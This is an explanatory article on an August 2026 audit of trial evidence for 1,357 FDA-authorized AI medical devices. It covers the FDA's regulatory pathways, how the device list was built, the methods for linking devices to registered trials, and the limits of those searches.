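# How the August 2026 audit of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices traced clinical trial evidence

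## What FDA authorization shows about an AI device

AI-enabled medical devices use machine learning or other AI methods to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. Some are standalone programs, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. Others are scanners or heart monitors with AI built in. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of these products companies may sell and publishes a list of AI devices it has authorized.

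Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) audited the trial evidence for these devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health on August 19. To find out whether the devices improve patients' health, they searched public records for clinical trials of the 1,357 devices that FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve devices (0.9%) had results on the public trial registry, and twelve (0.9%) had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was a patient-centered outcome, which roughly means survival, safety, well-being or the ability to function.

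The six authors come from engineering, medicine and biostatistics, at institutions that include the University of Toronto, MIT, Harvard, Johns Hopkins, the University of Bergen in Norway and Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda. They call their work an evidence census. They counted the devices that have public evidence of a given kind and recorded how the studies worked. Unlike a meta-analysis, the audit does not pool the results of several trials to estimate how much a treatment helps. It also cannot show whether a device outside the three helps patients a great deal or not at all.

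How surprising the figure of three is depends on what FDA asks of a device before it goes on sale.

### Three routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control FDA needs over them to be reasonably sure that they are safe and effective. Class III is for the riskiest devices, which sustain life, are very important for preventing harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. A new device starts in Class III by default. Its maker can seek premarket approval, the route for Class III, or show through 510(k) clearance or a De Novo request that the device belongs in a lower class.

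According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, premarket approval is the most stringent kind of device application. The maker has to prove the device safe and effective in its own right, and the application normally has a section on clinical investigations. FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* defines an effective device as one that brings "clinically significant results" to a significant portion of the patients it is for, and requires the proof to come mainly from well-controlled investigations. These don't have to be randomized trials that count deaths or disability. The control group can be historical, meaning earlier patients whose illness took a well-documented course. For a diagnostic device, the comparison can be between diagnoses rather than between patients' later health.

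In a 510(k) submission, the maker picks a predicate, an earlier device that reached the market legally, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the legal test. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA relies partly on its earlier conclusion that the predicate was safe and effective. It asks for more evidence the further the new device departs from the predicate in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

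In many cases non-clinical tests are enough and none of that evidence has to come from patients, the agency explained in a draft guidance, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023). Asking for clinical data in those cases would conflict with a legal rule that FDA request only the minimum information it needs. Clinical data may become necessary when the new device is for different patients or conditions, when its technology differs, when non-clinical tests are not enough, or when a new risk has been found with the predicate. Clinical data can include medical records, registries and published reports on a comparable device, so a maker can sometimes supply it without running a trial.

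The De Novo route is for a new type of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate to compare it with. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker must establish that regulatory controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that probable benefits outweigh probable risks. But the agency asks for clinical data only "if applicable", and laboratory tests may provide much of the evidence. When FDA grants a request, it creates a new category of device, usually with rules specific to that category, and the device can serve as a predicate for others.

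Almost all FDA-authorized AI devices went through the 510(k) pathway. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) examined all 1,614 authorizations on the FDA device list through June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 (2.5%) were De Novo grants and 21 (1.3%) were premarket approvals. Medical devices in general also mostly use 510(k). *Beyond the 510(k)* (2024) reports that about 99% of the more than 155,000 devices FDA has cleared or approved since 1976 went through it.

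For a typical AI device, authorization shows that FDA found it about as safe and effective as a device already sold, called the predicate. FDA does weigh probable benefit against probable risk in a 510(k) review, so *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI for heart scans, slightly overstates the law when it says that clearance certifies equivalence to the predicate but not clinical benefit. But FDA makes that judgment by comparison with the predicate, so a new device can be presumed beneficial even though nobody has measured the benefit in its own patients.

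### How a chain of predicates can carry a gap forward

Most predicates were themselves cleared by comparison with an older device. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different predicates for the AI devices that FDA cleared in 2024. Of these, 137 (97.2%) had come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, and about a third were not AI devices. Makers also have a practical reason to look for a predicate, since the median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 for De Novo.

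Suppose the first maker in such a line wins authorization with a study of accuracy on stored scans. The second maker has to show that its device is equivalent to the first, and a similar accuracy study can do that. The third maker compares its device with the second. Each maker may have fully met the legal standard, and FDA may have asked each for fresh performance data, but no one had to find out whether patients fared better. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe this as evidence gaps passing along chains of predicates. A trial of the first device would only partly solve the problem, because the later devices use different algorithms.

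Devices can also drift from the original predicate's purpose over successive clearances, which critics call "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) describes a chain that began with a kit for detecting illicit drugs, which FDA cleared in 1995. In 2005 the agency cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug kit as its predicate. In 2008 it cleared a test that helps identify where a cancer started, with the autoimmune software as its predicate. All three used a computer program that compares a sample with a database.

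AI devices usually differ less from their predicates. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (2026) covers products for intensive care, 24 of which FDA had cleared through 510(k). These typically differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a changed algorithm or patient group, though three had predicates for other conditions, body parts or types of image. However, a new device may repeat the flaws of a risky or ineffective predicate, according to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (2023), which cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that was recalled. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* confirms that a predicate need not still be on sale.

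In February 2018 FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for software that flags suspected strokes. The grant created a product code, FDA's label for a type of device, for programs that analyze scans and notify a specialist. By Alshahrani's count, FDA had cleared 85 further submissions from 27 groups of manufacturers under that code by June 2026, an unusually large number. Sharing a code does not prove that each of the 85 named the Viz.ai software as its predicate, and some will have named one another. A new device's predicate determines its product code. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) explains that the predicate also determines which special rules apply and what safety and effectiveness information the new device has to match. The evidence Viz.ai submitted in 2018 therefore matters for later devices too.

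### From accurate software to healthier patients

The Viz.ai software analyzes brain CT scans for a blockage in a large blood vessel. When it detects a possible blockage, it texts a neurovascular specialist, according to FDA's announcement of the decision. The doctor who first handles the case still reads the scan as usual at the same time, so the software is meant to bring in the specialist sooner.

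The company's main study was retrospective, meaning it used existing records. Viz.ai ran the software on 300 scans and compared its answers with those of two trained neuroradiologists, Imaging Technology News (2018) reported. Half the scans showed a blockage. Innolitics' *DEN170073*, a summary of the FDA decision, reports that the software flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly left 89.6% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It therefore missed about one in eight blockages and raised a false alarm on about one in ten blockage-free scans. In 44 cases where the software had correctly flagged a blockage, the alert went out after 7.32 minutes on average, compared with 58.72 minutes in ordinary care.

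These results are good, but they show little about how patients fared. One reason is that the mix of scans in the study differs from that in a hospital, where far fewer than half of the people scanned for a possible stroke may have a large blockage. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 do. At the accuracy above, the software would flag 88 of them, miss 12, and send about 94 false alerts. More than half of the alerts on the specialist's phone would be wrong, even though the software looked about 90% accurate in the study. A study of stored scans cannot show whether the specialist would keep answering promptly under those conditions.

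The timing result also covers only cases that the software got right. A patient whose blockage the software missed gains no time, and could lose some if staff come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no blockage.

An early alert helps only if it leads to effective treatment. The specialist has to see the message and act on it, the hospital has to have a treatment team ready or arrange a transfer, and the patient has to still be treatable. A 51-minute lead can be lost at any of these points. If the patient would have waited for an operating room anyway, the early alert changes nothing. When the FDA authorized the software, Robert Ochs, then a senior agency official for radiological health, described its benefits cautiously. According to MobiHealthNews' *Viz.ai’s stroke-detecting CDS app receives FDA nod*, he said that it "could benefit patients" through earlier notice,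 and that "faster treatment may lessen the extent or progression of a stroke". That is a reasonable prediction, but testing it requires a study that follows patients.

A prospective study collects its data after the study begins. Hospitals would install the stroke software, enroll patients as they arrive and record what happens to them. This would test the software with the scans and staff hospitals actually have, but the cause of any improvement would still be uncertain. If patients did better in the year after installation, the reason might be the software or a second specialist hired around the same time.

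A randomized trial avoids this problem by leaving the choice to chance. Researchers might draw lots among 40 hospitals to decide which switch the software on, then compare how many stroke patients in each group can live independently three months later. With enough hospitals, differences in staffing and patients tend to even out between the groups. If one group still does clearly better, the software is the most likely explanation.

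Researchers choose a study's design separately from what it measures, so a prospective study may measure only accuracy, and a randomized trial may measure only time saved. Abulibdeh and colleagues treat accuracy as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in that does not itself show benefit to patients, so a device can have a linked trial and still not be one of the three.

To find trials of either kind, they relied on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical studies run by the US National Library of Medicine. Researchers enter a study's plan there, and sometimes its results. The registry gives each study an NCT number, which consists of the letters NCT and eight digits. When a device's public FDA summary included an NCT number, the auditors could use it to find the trial.

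## How the list of 1,357 devices was assembled

Abulibdeh and colleagues took their devices from two public catalogues, the FDA device list and AI Central. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs AI Central as a directory for doctors choosing imaging software. The researchers included every AI device in either catalogue as of December 5, 2025, and removed duplicates. This left 1,357 devices, the denominator of their headline percentages.

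### How FDA finds AI devices

FDA publishes its list as a table with one row for each authorization. Each row gives the decision date, submission number, device name, company, product code and lead review panel, which is roughly the medical specialty under which FDA reviewed the device. The submission number links to an FDA database entry with the public documents.

FDA chooses devices for the table mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summary descriptions of its authorization documents, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. It takes the terms from its own glossary. It also uses the device's classification, since some product codes exist only for AI software.

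Whether a device is listed therefore depends partly on how its maker describes it. Suppose two companies build the same kind of neural network into their CT scanners to reduce image noise. The first mentions "deep learning" in its public summary, and the second mentions only "advanced image processing". Both scanners have the ordinary product code for CT, which doesn't indicate that a device uses AI. FDA would probably list the first scanner and miss the second.

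FDA warns that the list "is not a comprehensive resource" and encourages makers to put information about AI in their public summaries so that it can identify more devices. If FDA has not published a device's summary when it collects data for an update, the device has to wait for a later one. Updates are irregular, and the July 2025 update was the first since September 2024 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

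So 1,357 is best read as the number of authorizations that FDA had recognized as involving AI and posted. The full number is probably higher by an unknown amount.

### What the second catalogue added

AI Central could in principle have filled some of these gaps, but only for imaging products, not for a heart-rhythm monitor or a blood test that FDA had missed. ACR describes it as a source on FDA-cleared radiology and medical imaging products, which its editors compile from public FDA data, vendors' information and doctors' feedback. It is also not an independent check on FDA's records, because ACR's announcement of an update says its staff pull product information directly from 510(k) documents.

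The second catalogue, AI Central, seems to have added nothing to the total. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, downloaded the FDA list on January 5, 2026, and counted 1,357 rows, the same number as the audit. AI Central may have supplied some extra devices and the auditors may have removed the same number of FDA rows, but that would be quite a coincidence.

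The match also helps to show what "removing duplicates" meant. The auditors compared maker name, device name and submission number. They could have merged all rows with the same maker and product, or removed a row only when the submission number also matched. Merging would have shrunk the list a lot. For example, FDA cleared Philips's EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems five times between April 10 and July 24, 2025, and three of the five rows have identical names. Since the total did not shrink, the auditors most likely removed only devices that appeared in both catalogues and kept repeat authorizations of the same product.

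### What the December 5 cutoff covers

The snapshot of FDA's list is dated December 5, but the latest decision in it is from September 29. Murphy reported in *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* that FDA updated the list in the first week of December 2025 and that the new entries dated from mid-July to the end of September. The audit therefore leaves out devices that FDA authorized in October, November and the first days of December, although its stated scope is all devices through December 5.

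Later copies of the list give a rough idea of how many are missing. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded it on March 1, 2026, and found 1,430 authorizations with decision dates in 2025 or earlier, 73 more than the audit has. Some of the 73 came after December 5, so the audit could not have included them. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, also counted 1,430. They give December 31, 2025, as their download date, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,357 rows that Rowe and colleagues found five days later.

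The audit's reference list says the auditors visited the FDA list on July 29, 2025, and AI Central on August 29. They can't have obtained the final list on the first date, because the FDA list had only 1,247 devices in July, according to Allyn, writing in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America. The auditors must have gone back for a newer copy and left the old date in place. It is unclear whether they also went back to AI Central.

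FDA's list has since grown by 257 entries, or 19%, to the 1,614 that Alshahrani examined. That count comes from a copy made on October 15, 2026, of a page FDA had last updated on September 4. Of the added entries, 181 date from the first half of 2026 and 76 from 2025 or earlier. Dividing the audit's three devices by 1,614 would not give a valid updated percentage, because the auditors did not search for trials of the added devices.

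### The count by specialty

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices in the audit, or 78%. Another 126 are in cardiovascular medicine, 62 in neurology, 22 in anesthesiology and 88 in other specialties.

These labels look like FDA's review panels, which don't always match where doctors use a device. Lee and Youn give the example of software that flags urgent scans, which counts as radiology although emergency physicians or neurologists may act on it. FDA also puts software for reading dental X-rays under radiology. The anesthesiology panel handles much besides anesthesia. By Alshahrani's count, the entries added to it since 2023 are mostly home tests for sleep apnea and programs that analyze lung sounds.

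The audit's radiology count is higher than other counts from the same version of the list. Murphy reported 1,039 radiology devices after the December update, and Rowe and colleagues found 1,038 in January.

| Specialty | Abulibdeh and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiology | 1,059 | 1,038 |
| Cardiovascular | 126 | 130 |
| Neurology | 62 | 62 |
| All others | 110 | 127 |
| Total | 1,357 | 1,357 |

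Because the totals agree, it is most likely that both teams had the same devices and that the auditors put about 21 of them under radiology that FDA files elsewhere. The later list also suggests that the audit's radiology count is too high. Golshani and Joseph found 1,094 radiology authorizations among their 1,430. If the earlier count was 1,038, 56 of the 73 additions (77%) were in radiology, which is close to the usual share. If it was the audit's 1,059, only 35 (48%) were.

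It is unknown why the auditors would have moved these devices. They may have used AI Central's labels for some heart or brain imaging products, but their article does not explain how they assigned specialties. A device-by-device comparison would settle it. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the auditors, as saying that the full device list "and trial identifiers are published with the paper". The audit article's Methods section includes the same statement. However, the article describes its two supporting files as a dataset on the linked trials and a document with extended methods and results, and neither description mentions a list of all 1,357 devices.

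The discrepancy hardly matters for the headline result. Moving 21 devices changes radiology's share from 76.5% to 78% and leaves the total alone.

### Entries are not products

The 1,357 devices are counted by row of the FDA device list, and each row stands for one authorization rather than one product. A maker may need a new authorization when it changes a product or adds a function. The five Philips rows, for example, are all for one family of ultrasound machines. One authorization can also cover several products, as in a row from July 2025 that covers ten Samsung ultrasound systems, from the V4 to the cV8.

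Repeats are a much more common problem. Rowe and colleagues merged rows with the same maker and device name, ignoring version numbers, which reduced the 1,357 entries to 1,063 products. Alshahrani used a similar method to reduce the longer list from 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices.

This can change a percentage. For example, a list of ten entries might contain five successive versions of one ultrasound system and five other products, making six products in all. One of the six might have a registered trial.

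If the trial tested a product with a single entry, one in ten entries (10%) and one in six products (17%) have a trial. If the trial tested the ultrasound system instead, and the maker cites the trial in all five submissions, five in ten entries (50%) have one, but the share of products is still 17%. Counting entries can therefore understate or overstate the share of products with a trial, depending on whether the products with trials are the ones with many entries.

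If the audit's 34 devices with a linked trial are all different products, they make up 3.2% of 1,063 products, compared with 2.5% of the 1,357 entries. The three devices with a patient-centered outcome make up 0.28% of products, compared with 0.22% of entries. If some of the 34 are versions of the same product, the share of products with a linked trial would be lower than 3.2%, and could be lower than 2.5%.

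Products aren't obviously the better unit, though. Alshahrani found that 35 entries from the company Aidoc covered six product names, mostly because Aidoc had obtained successive clearances for its triage software to flag different findings. Counting each authorization separately makes sense for these entries, because a trial showing that patients benefit from alerts about one condition would not show that they benefit from alerts about another, even if both programs have the same name. It makes less sense when a manufacturer seeks a new authorization for a modestly upgraded scanner, since a trial of the previous version may still be informative.

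There is also a case for leaving some devices out of the denominator. By Alshahrani's count, about a quarter of the entries on the FDA device list are for imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners, whose AI typically reduces noise, helps position the patient or takes measurements. Rowe and colleagues also found 15 entries for workflow and information management, such as systems that route images to other programs. Few people would expect a maker to run a trial measuring survival for such software. But removing a quarter of the 1,357 devices would only raise the three devices' share from 0.2% to 0.3%, and even a denominator of 500 would give 0.6%.

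The choice matters more for comparisons between specialties. Radiology makes up 74.1% of the 1,063 products, or about 788, so roughly 250 of the 294 repeat entries are in radiology. Counting entries therefore lowers radiology's trial rate more than it lowers the combined rate of the other specialties.

### What the auditors did not record about each device

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically extract the regulatory route, risk class or degree of autonomy (whether the software assists a doctor or acts without one) for all 1,357 devices.

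As a result, the audit can't show whether riskier devices have better evidence. An unsupervised program that rules out a disease and a tool that measures the angle of a bone each count as one device, although the lack of an outcome trial is much more worrying for the first. Readers also can't tell how many of the 34 devices with linked trials went through premarket approval, where applications normally include clinical investigations. If many did, the rate among ordinary 510(k) devices would be lower than 2.5%.

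The auditors' statements about route are hard to reconcile. In the Methods section, they refer readers to a detailed breakdown by route in the supplement, and the supplement's contents list a section with that title. But in the Limitations section, they write that they did not systematically extract the route for every device. Both could be true if the breakdown is partial or came from another source. The article itself does not compare trial rates by route.

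Comparing the devices by regulatory pathway would have taken little work, because the submission number begins with K for a 510(k) clearance, DEN for a De Novo grant and P for a premarket approval. Golshani and Joseph sorted their 1,430 authorizations this way and found only 17 premarket approvals. Risk class takes more effort because it isn't in the table, but Rowe and colleagues looked it up for all 1,357 entries and found 1,341 in Class II and 16 in Class III. With only 16 devices in Class III, a single linked trial would change that class's rate by about six percentage points, so even a complete analysis could have given only a rough answer. Autonomy would be the hardest of the three to add, since someone would have to read what each maker says its device is for.

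## How devices were linked to registered trials and publications

The FDA device list has no column for clinical trials, so Abulibdeh and colleagues ran three searches, mostly with automated scripts, to find out which of the 1,357 devices had been in a trial.

The auditors first searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical articles. A script combined variants of each device's name, and identifiers for its maker, with five terms for patient outcomes: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications. Next, a script extracted trial registration numbers (NCT numbers) from FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and reviewers checked them by hand. Finally, the auditors searched PubMed for each NCT number to find articles about the trial.

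### One device through the three searches

PulseSight, an imaginary product from an imaginary company called Norvia, is software that checks recordings from a chest patch for an irregular heartbeat. FDA cleared it in 2023. Its FDA page lists the NCT number of a study in which Norvia collected recordings from 300 patients and compared the software's results with cardiologists' readings.

The name search looks in PubMed for articles that contain "PulseSight", "Pulse Sight" or "Norvia" together with one of the outcome terms. It would find an article whose abstract reports readmissions among PulseSight patients, but not one whose abstract mentions only "a commercially available algorithm", because PubMed searches titles, abstracts and index terms rather than full articles. It could also miss an article about strokes or quality of life, which the auditors count as patient-centered outcomes but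 do not include among their five terms. The terms do include length of stay, which the auditors classify elsewhere as a process endpoint.

The FDA-page search finds the NCT number. A reviewer opens the registry record, confirms that the trial was of PulseSight, and copies out its size, exclusions and primary endpoint. The reviewer has to confirm this because an FDA page could also cite a trial that only supplied recordings for a company to test its software on. PulseSight counts among the 34 devices with a linked trial, but not among the three with a patient-centered outcome, because Norvia's study measured agreement with cardiologists.

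For the last search, the script sends PubMed the NCT number followed by "[si]", which restricts the search to a field for secondary identifiers. *Linking ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed to Track Results of Interventional Human Clinical Trials* (Huser and Cimino, 2013) explains that the National Library of Medicine fills this field with registry numbers from article abstracts. If Norvia put the number in its abstract, PulseSight counts as published. If the number appears only in the body of the paper, or not at all, the search finds nothing.

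Suppose that several hospitals start their own randomized trial of PulseSight in 2024. They assign 5,000 patients to PulseSight or usual care, count strokes, and register the trial. The auditors hoped to count studies like this, but the FDA page was written in 2023 and doesn't include the trial's NCT number. The FDA-page search therefore misses the trial, and so does the last search, which looks up only numbers already found by the FDA-page search. The name search can find the trial only if the hospitals have published a paper about it and the abstract includes a term such as "mortality".

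### What each search found

The FDA-page search identified 34 devices with a linked trial, and the NCT-number search identified 12 with a peer-reviewed publication. Registry records showed that 12 devices had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The auditors do not report how many devices had both posted results and a publication.

The main article gives no separate figure for the name search, which seems to have added nothing to the final count. All three devices with a patient-centered outcome are among the 34 with a linked trial, so no device was counted because of a published outcome study alone. The auditors may have found no such study for the other 1,323 devices, or they may have found some and excluded them because they accepted only trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and linked to a device. Finding none would be weak evidence that few outcome studies exist, whereas excluding some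 would mean that the figure of three omits outcome testing the auditors knew about.

The supplement may settle this. The article's list of supporting files says it has sections on the three-phase search and on search strategy and code availability. The main text doesn't link to any code. Readers could check the 34 links using the accompanying spreadsheet, which gives each linked trial's NCT number, design, size, locations and exclusions. Checking the other 1,323 devices would mean repeating the search.

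### How an NCT number reaches an FDA page

The FDA-page search can find a trial only if its NCT number appears on a page FDA publishes. Since December 26, 2007, US law has required companies to attach a certification to many kinds of drug and device applications, including 510(k) submissions and premarket approval applications. Companies use Form FDA 3674 to certify that they have met the legal requirements for reporting trials to ClinicalTrials.gov, and they must give the NCT numbers "where available". Leaving out the certification or knowingly submitting a false one is a prohibited act, according to FDA's guidance on the form (FDA, 2017).

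However, most 510(k) submissions do not include or refer to information from a clinical trial, according to the guidance, and FDA does not intend to enforce the form requirement for those. It recommends the form for 510(k)s that do and for every new premarket approval application, but does not list De Novo requests.

The company sends the form to FDA with its submission. FDA then notifies the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the registry, and the two agencies use the NCT numbers to link material on FDA's website to the matching trial records. The company can also make a number public by including it in the summary when describing its study.

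It isn't entirely clear whether the auditors' script read the links that the agencies create, the companies' own documents, or both. The auditors mention "links embedded in FDA 510(k) summary pages", which suggests the agencies' links. But they also warn that they could not get the full text of every summary page, which suggests the companies' documents. A script that read only one of these would miss numbers that appear only in the other.

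The auditors also mention only 510(k) pages. If they meant this literally, they skipped the documents for De Novo grants and premarket approvals. Devices authorized by these two routes are a small part of the list, but those with premarket approval are among the most likely to have a registered trial. The wording may be imprecise, because the auditors use submission numbers from all three routes elsewhere in their methods.

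### Which studies companies have to register

A study has an NCT number only if someone registered it, and the law requires registration for a fairly narrow group of device studies. The requirement covers an "applicable device clinical trial", which the statute defines as a prospective clinical study of health outcomes that compares a device with a control in human subjects. Federal regulations exclude small feasibility trials and trials of prototypes whose primary outcome concerns feasibility rather than health. Studies of children that FDA orders after a device goes on sale also count as applicable trials.

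For studies that began on or after January 18, 2017, the regulations set out this definition as a checklist, which Counsel Stack's *§ 11.22 Which applicable clinical trials must be registered?* reproduces. The study must be interventional, meaning that researchers assign participants to receive something, and its primary purpose must not be to test feasibility. A comparison group isn't required. The study must also involve a device that FDA regulates and have some tie to the United States, such as a hospital there.

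The table applies these rules to five typical studies.

| Study | Does the law require registration? |
|---|---|
| A company runs its software on 300 stored scans | No |
| Doctors read stored scans with and without the software | Almost certainly not |
| The software runs in the background on new patients' scans, and doctors don't see its output | Probably not, because the study is observational |
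| A company tries a new sensor on ten people to see whether it works | No, because it is a small feasibility study |
| Hospitals assign patients to care with or without the software and measure disability | Yes, if the study has a tie to the United States |

The second row describes a retrospective reader study, a standard way to test imaging software. Neither FDA's guidance nor the checklist mentions reader studies by name, but a study of stored scans isn't prospective, and nobody assigns the patients to anything. Even if the doctors count as the participants, how well they read old scans is not a health outcome.

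Companies can also register studies voluntarily, and the full regulations on GovInfo (2016) include a section on such submissions. Many of the 34 linked trials may have been registered this way. Abulibdeh and colleagues classified 62% of them (about 21) as observational. If they took that label from the registry, the law probably did not require registration for most of the linked trials. A company that did the same kind of study without registering it would look the same in the audit as one that did no study.

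A registered trial may not be public immediately. An applicable trial must be registered within 21 days after the first patient enrolls. But if FDA has never cleared or approved the device, NIH normally keeps the record private until FDA does so, then posts it within 30 days, though the company can agree to earlier posting. This rule keeps competitors from learning about products in development. It should hardly affect the audit. The most recent of the 1,357 authorizations was on September 29, 2025, so any record NIH had held back should have become public by October 29, five weeks before the auditors' cutoff.

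### Why radiology has so few links

Three of the 1,059 radiology devices (0.3%) have a linked trial, compared with 31 of the 298 devices in other specialties (10.4%). Devices outside radiology are about 37 times as likely to have one.

Registration rules probably explain part of this gap. The maker of a wearable heart sensor has to test it on people, and may well register the study. The maker of software that reads CT scans can collect stored scans from several hospitals, measure accuracy or run a reader study, and submit the results to FDA without doing a study that the law requires it to register. The device's FDA page would then have no NCT number for a script to find.

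Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the auditors, told AuntMinnie that radiology has the thinnest prospective evidence base of any major specialty. He may be right, because stored scans make it easy to avoid prospective studies, but the audit can't establish it. A company could run its software on new patients' scans for a year without having to register anything. The auditors could trace an NCT number for 0.3% of radiology devices, but the share with a prospective study could be a good deal higher. Audits that searched the text of FDA summaries for prospective studies, registered or not, have found more of them.

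The same rules explain the figure of three much less well. A reader study of stored scans has no patient-centered endpoint, so registering all such studies would not have added any devices to the three. A US trial that assigns patients to care with or without a device and then measures their health must be registered. If the auditors missed outcome trials, most of those trials are probably registered, with NCT numbers that are not on the FDA pages.

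### Trials that FDA pages leave out

The most obvious reason for a missing number is that the trial began after the company applied. A 510(k) summary describes the evidence the company had at that point, and FDA doesn't normally rewrite it when a new trial begins. Outcome trials often have to come later. A company seeking clearance has a strong reason to finish quickly with an accuracy study. Once the device is cleared, hospitals can buy it and may want to know whether it helps their patients.

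Who runs a trial also affects whether the search finds it. If a university hospital tests a device with its own money, the hospital holds the NCT number. The company has no duty to add that number to an old FDA page and may not know about the trial. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 linked trials, as one would expect from a search of documents that companies write, so this proportion is poor evidence about who tests AI devices in general.

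Trials abroad are even harder to find. The auditors searched only for ClinicalTrials.gov records, whose numbers begin with NCT, but a trial of an American device in Germany or Japan may be on a national registry that numbers its trials differently. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers*, a study of German university hospitals, covered 2,253 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and another 642 on the German registry. Few of these will have tested AI devices, but a search limited to NCT numbers would have missed more than a fifth of the total.

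Some FDA documents are also hard for a script to read. In *FDA AI Search*, Kavishwar and Lotter (2026) describe FDA's databases as containing limited metadata and PDF summaries that users can't search. They used a language model to extract information from the summaries and built a search site for AI devices. The auditors acknowledge that unreadable summary pages may have caused them to miss some links, but don't report how many there were. Ten such pages would hardly matter, but 300 would mean that more than a fifth of the list was effectively never searched.

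The search can also miss links when a product has been authorized more than once. If a company cites a trial in its first 510(k) for a product, but the summaries for later versions describe only bench tests, the search links the trial only to the first version.

A search could instead start from the registry. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, searched ClinicalTrials.gov by keyword and found 8,532 AI-related trials. Many of these must involve experimental tools or products that FDA has never authorized, so the difference between 8,532 and the 34 trials the auditors found does not measure how many they missed. But if just 1% tested an FDA-authorized device, that would be about 85 trials, two and a half times the auditors' total. The auditors looked for device names only in PubMed, but someone could also match the names of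 devices and makers against the registry records.

This limits how doctors can use the published trial identifiers. A radiologist who looks up a tool would see only the registered trials that the auditors could trace from FDA's pages, although Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that the radiologist could "see exactly what public evidence stands behind it". Practices will learn more by asking vendors for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint before buying, as Cajas Ordóñez suggested, because a vendor can name even a trial that started last month.

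### How many papers an NCT search misses

Researchers have tested the last step, from an NCT number to a published paper, much more thoroughly. It often fails.

Huser and Cimino looked at 8,907 drug and other interventional trials that finished between 2006 and 2009. A PubMed search by NCT number could find an article for only 23.2% of them. Counting articles that those running a trial had added to its registry record raised this to 27.8%, which left 72.2% with no computer-readable link to a paper. Some of those trials never produced a paper, so 72.2% is not the search's failure rate.

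Measuring how often automatic matching misses papers requires searching by hand as well. Bashir, Bourgeois and Dunn (2017), in *A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations*, collected studies that had done so. Across the 12 that reported both figures, automatic matching found papers for a median of 23% of registered trials, and manual searching found papers for a further 17%. A search by registration number alone would therefore typically have missed about two in five of the papers eventually found. Bashir and colleagues found no sign that automatic matching had improved over time.

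One study in their review is especially relevant because it covered diagnostic accuracy, which most of the audit's linked trials also measured. Its researchers found papers for 224 of 418 registered studies. They found 154 of these (69%) by automatic matching, 64 from details such as titles and investigators' names, and six by writing to investigators.

More recent figures are worse. In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) searched by hand for papers from 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. They found 750 papers, of which 276 (37%) had the registration number in the abstract. A PubMed search that relies on abstracts would miss most of the rest. More than half of the trials had no drug-trial phase, and this group includes device studies.

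*The TrialsTracker*, a paper about a tool that automatically checks for unpublished trials, argues that researchers are to blame if they leave a trial's registration number out of the abstract, because medical journals have asked for it there since 2005. This is a reasonable way to hold researchers to account, but it doesn't help estimate how many trials have a paper. *regCOVID*, a project to track publications from Covid-19 studies, cites an earlier finding that if a trial has no linked paper, the chance that no paper exists may be as low as 56%.

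These rates suggest that more than 12 of the audit's 34 devices have a published trial. The true number would be about 17 if the search found 69% of the papers, and about 33 if it found only 37%. The higher figure is hard to believe because it would include nearly all of the devices. The auditors may also have found some papers by hand, since reviewers opened each registry record and used published articles to fill in details.

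A missing paper lowers only the count of publications, not the figures of 34 and three. The auditors included trials whether or not they had been published, and could classify their primary endpoints from the registry records.

### How far off the figure of three could be

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge three limits on their search. They relied on public sources, so they may have missed companies' internal studies. They could not read every FDA summary page, and they did not systematically look for unregistered studies in the published literature. They say they chose this approach to assess transparency and the practice of registering trials in advance.

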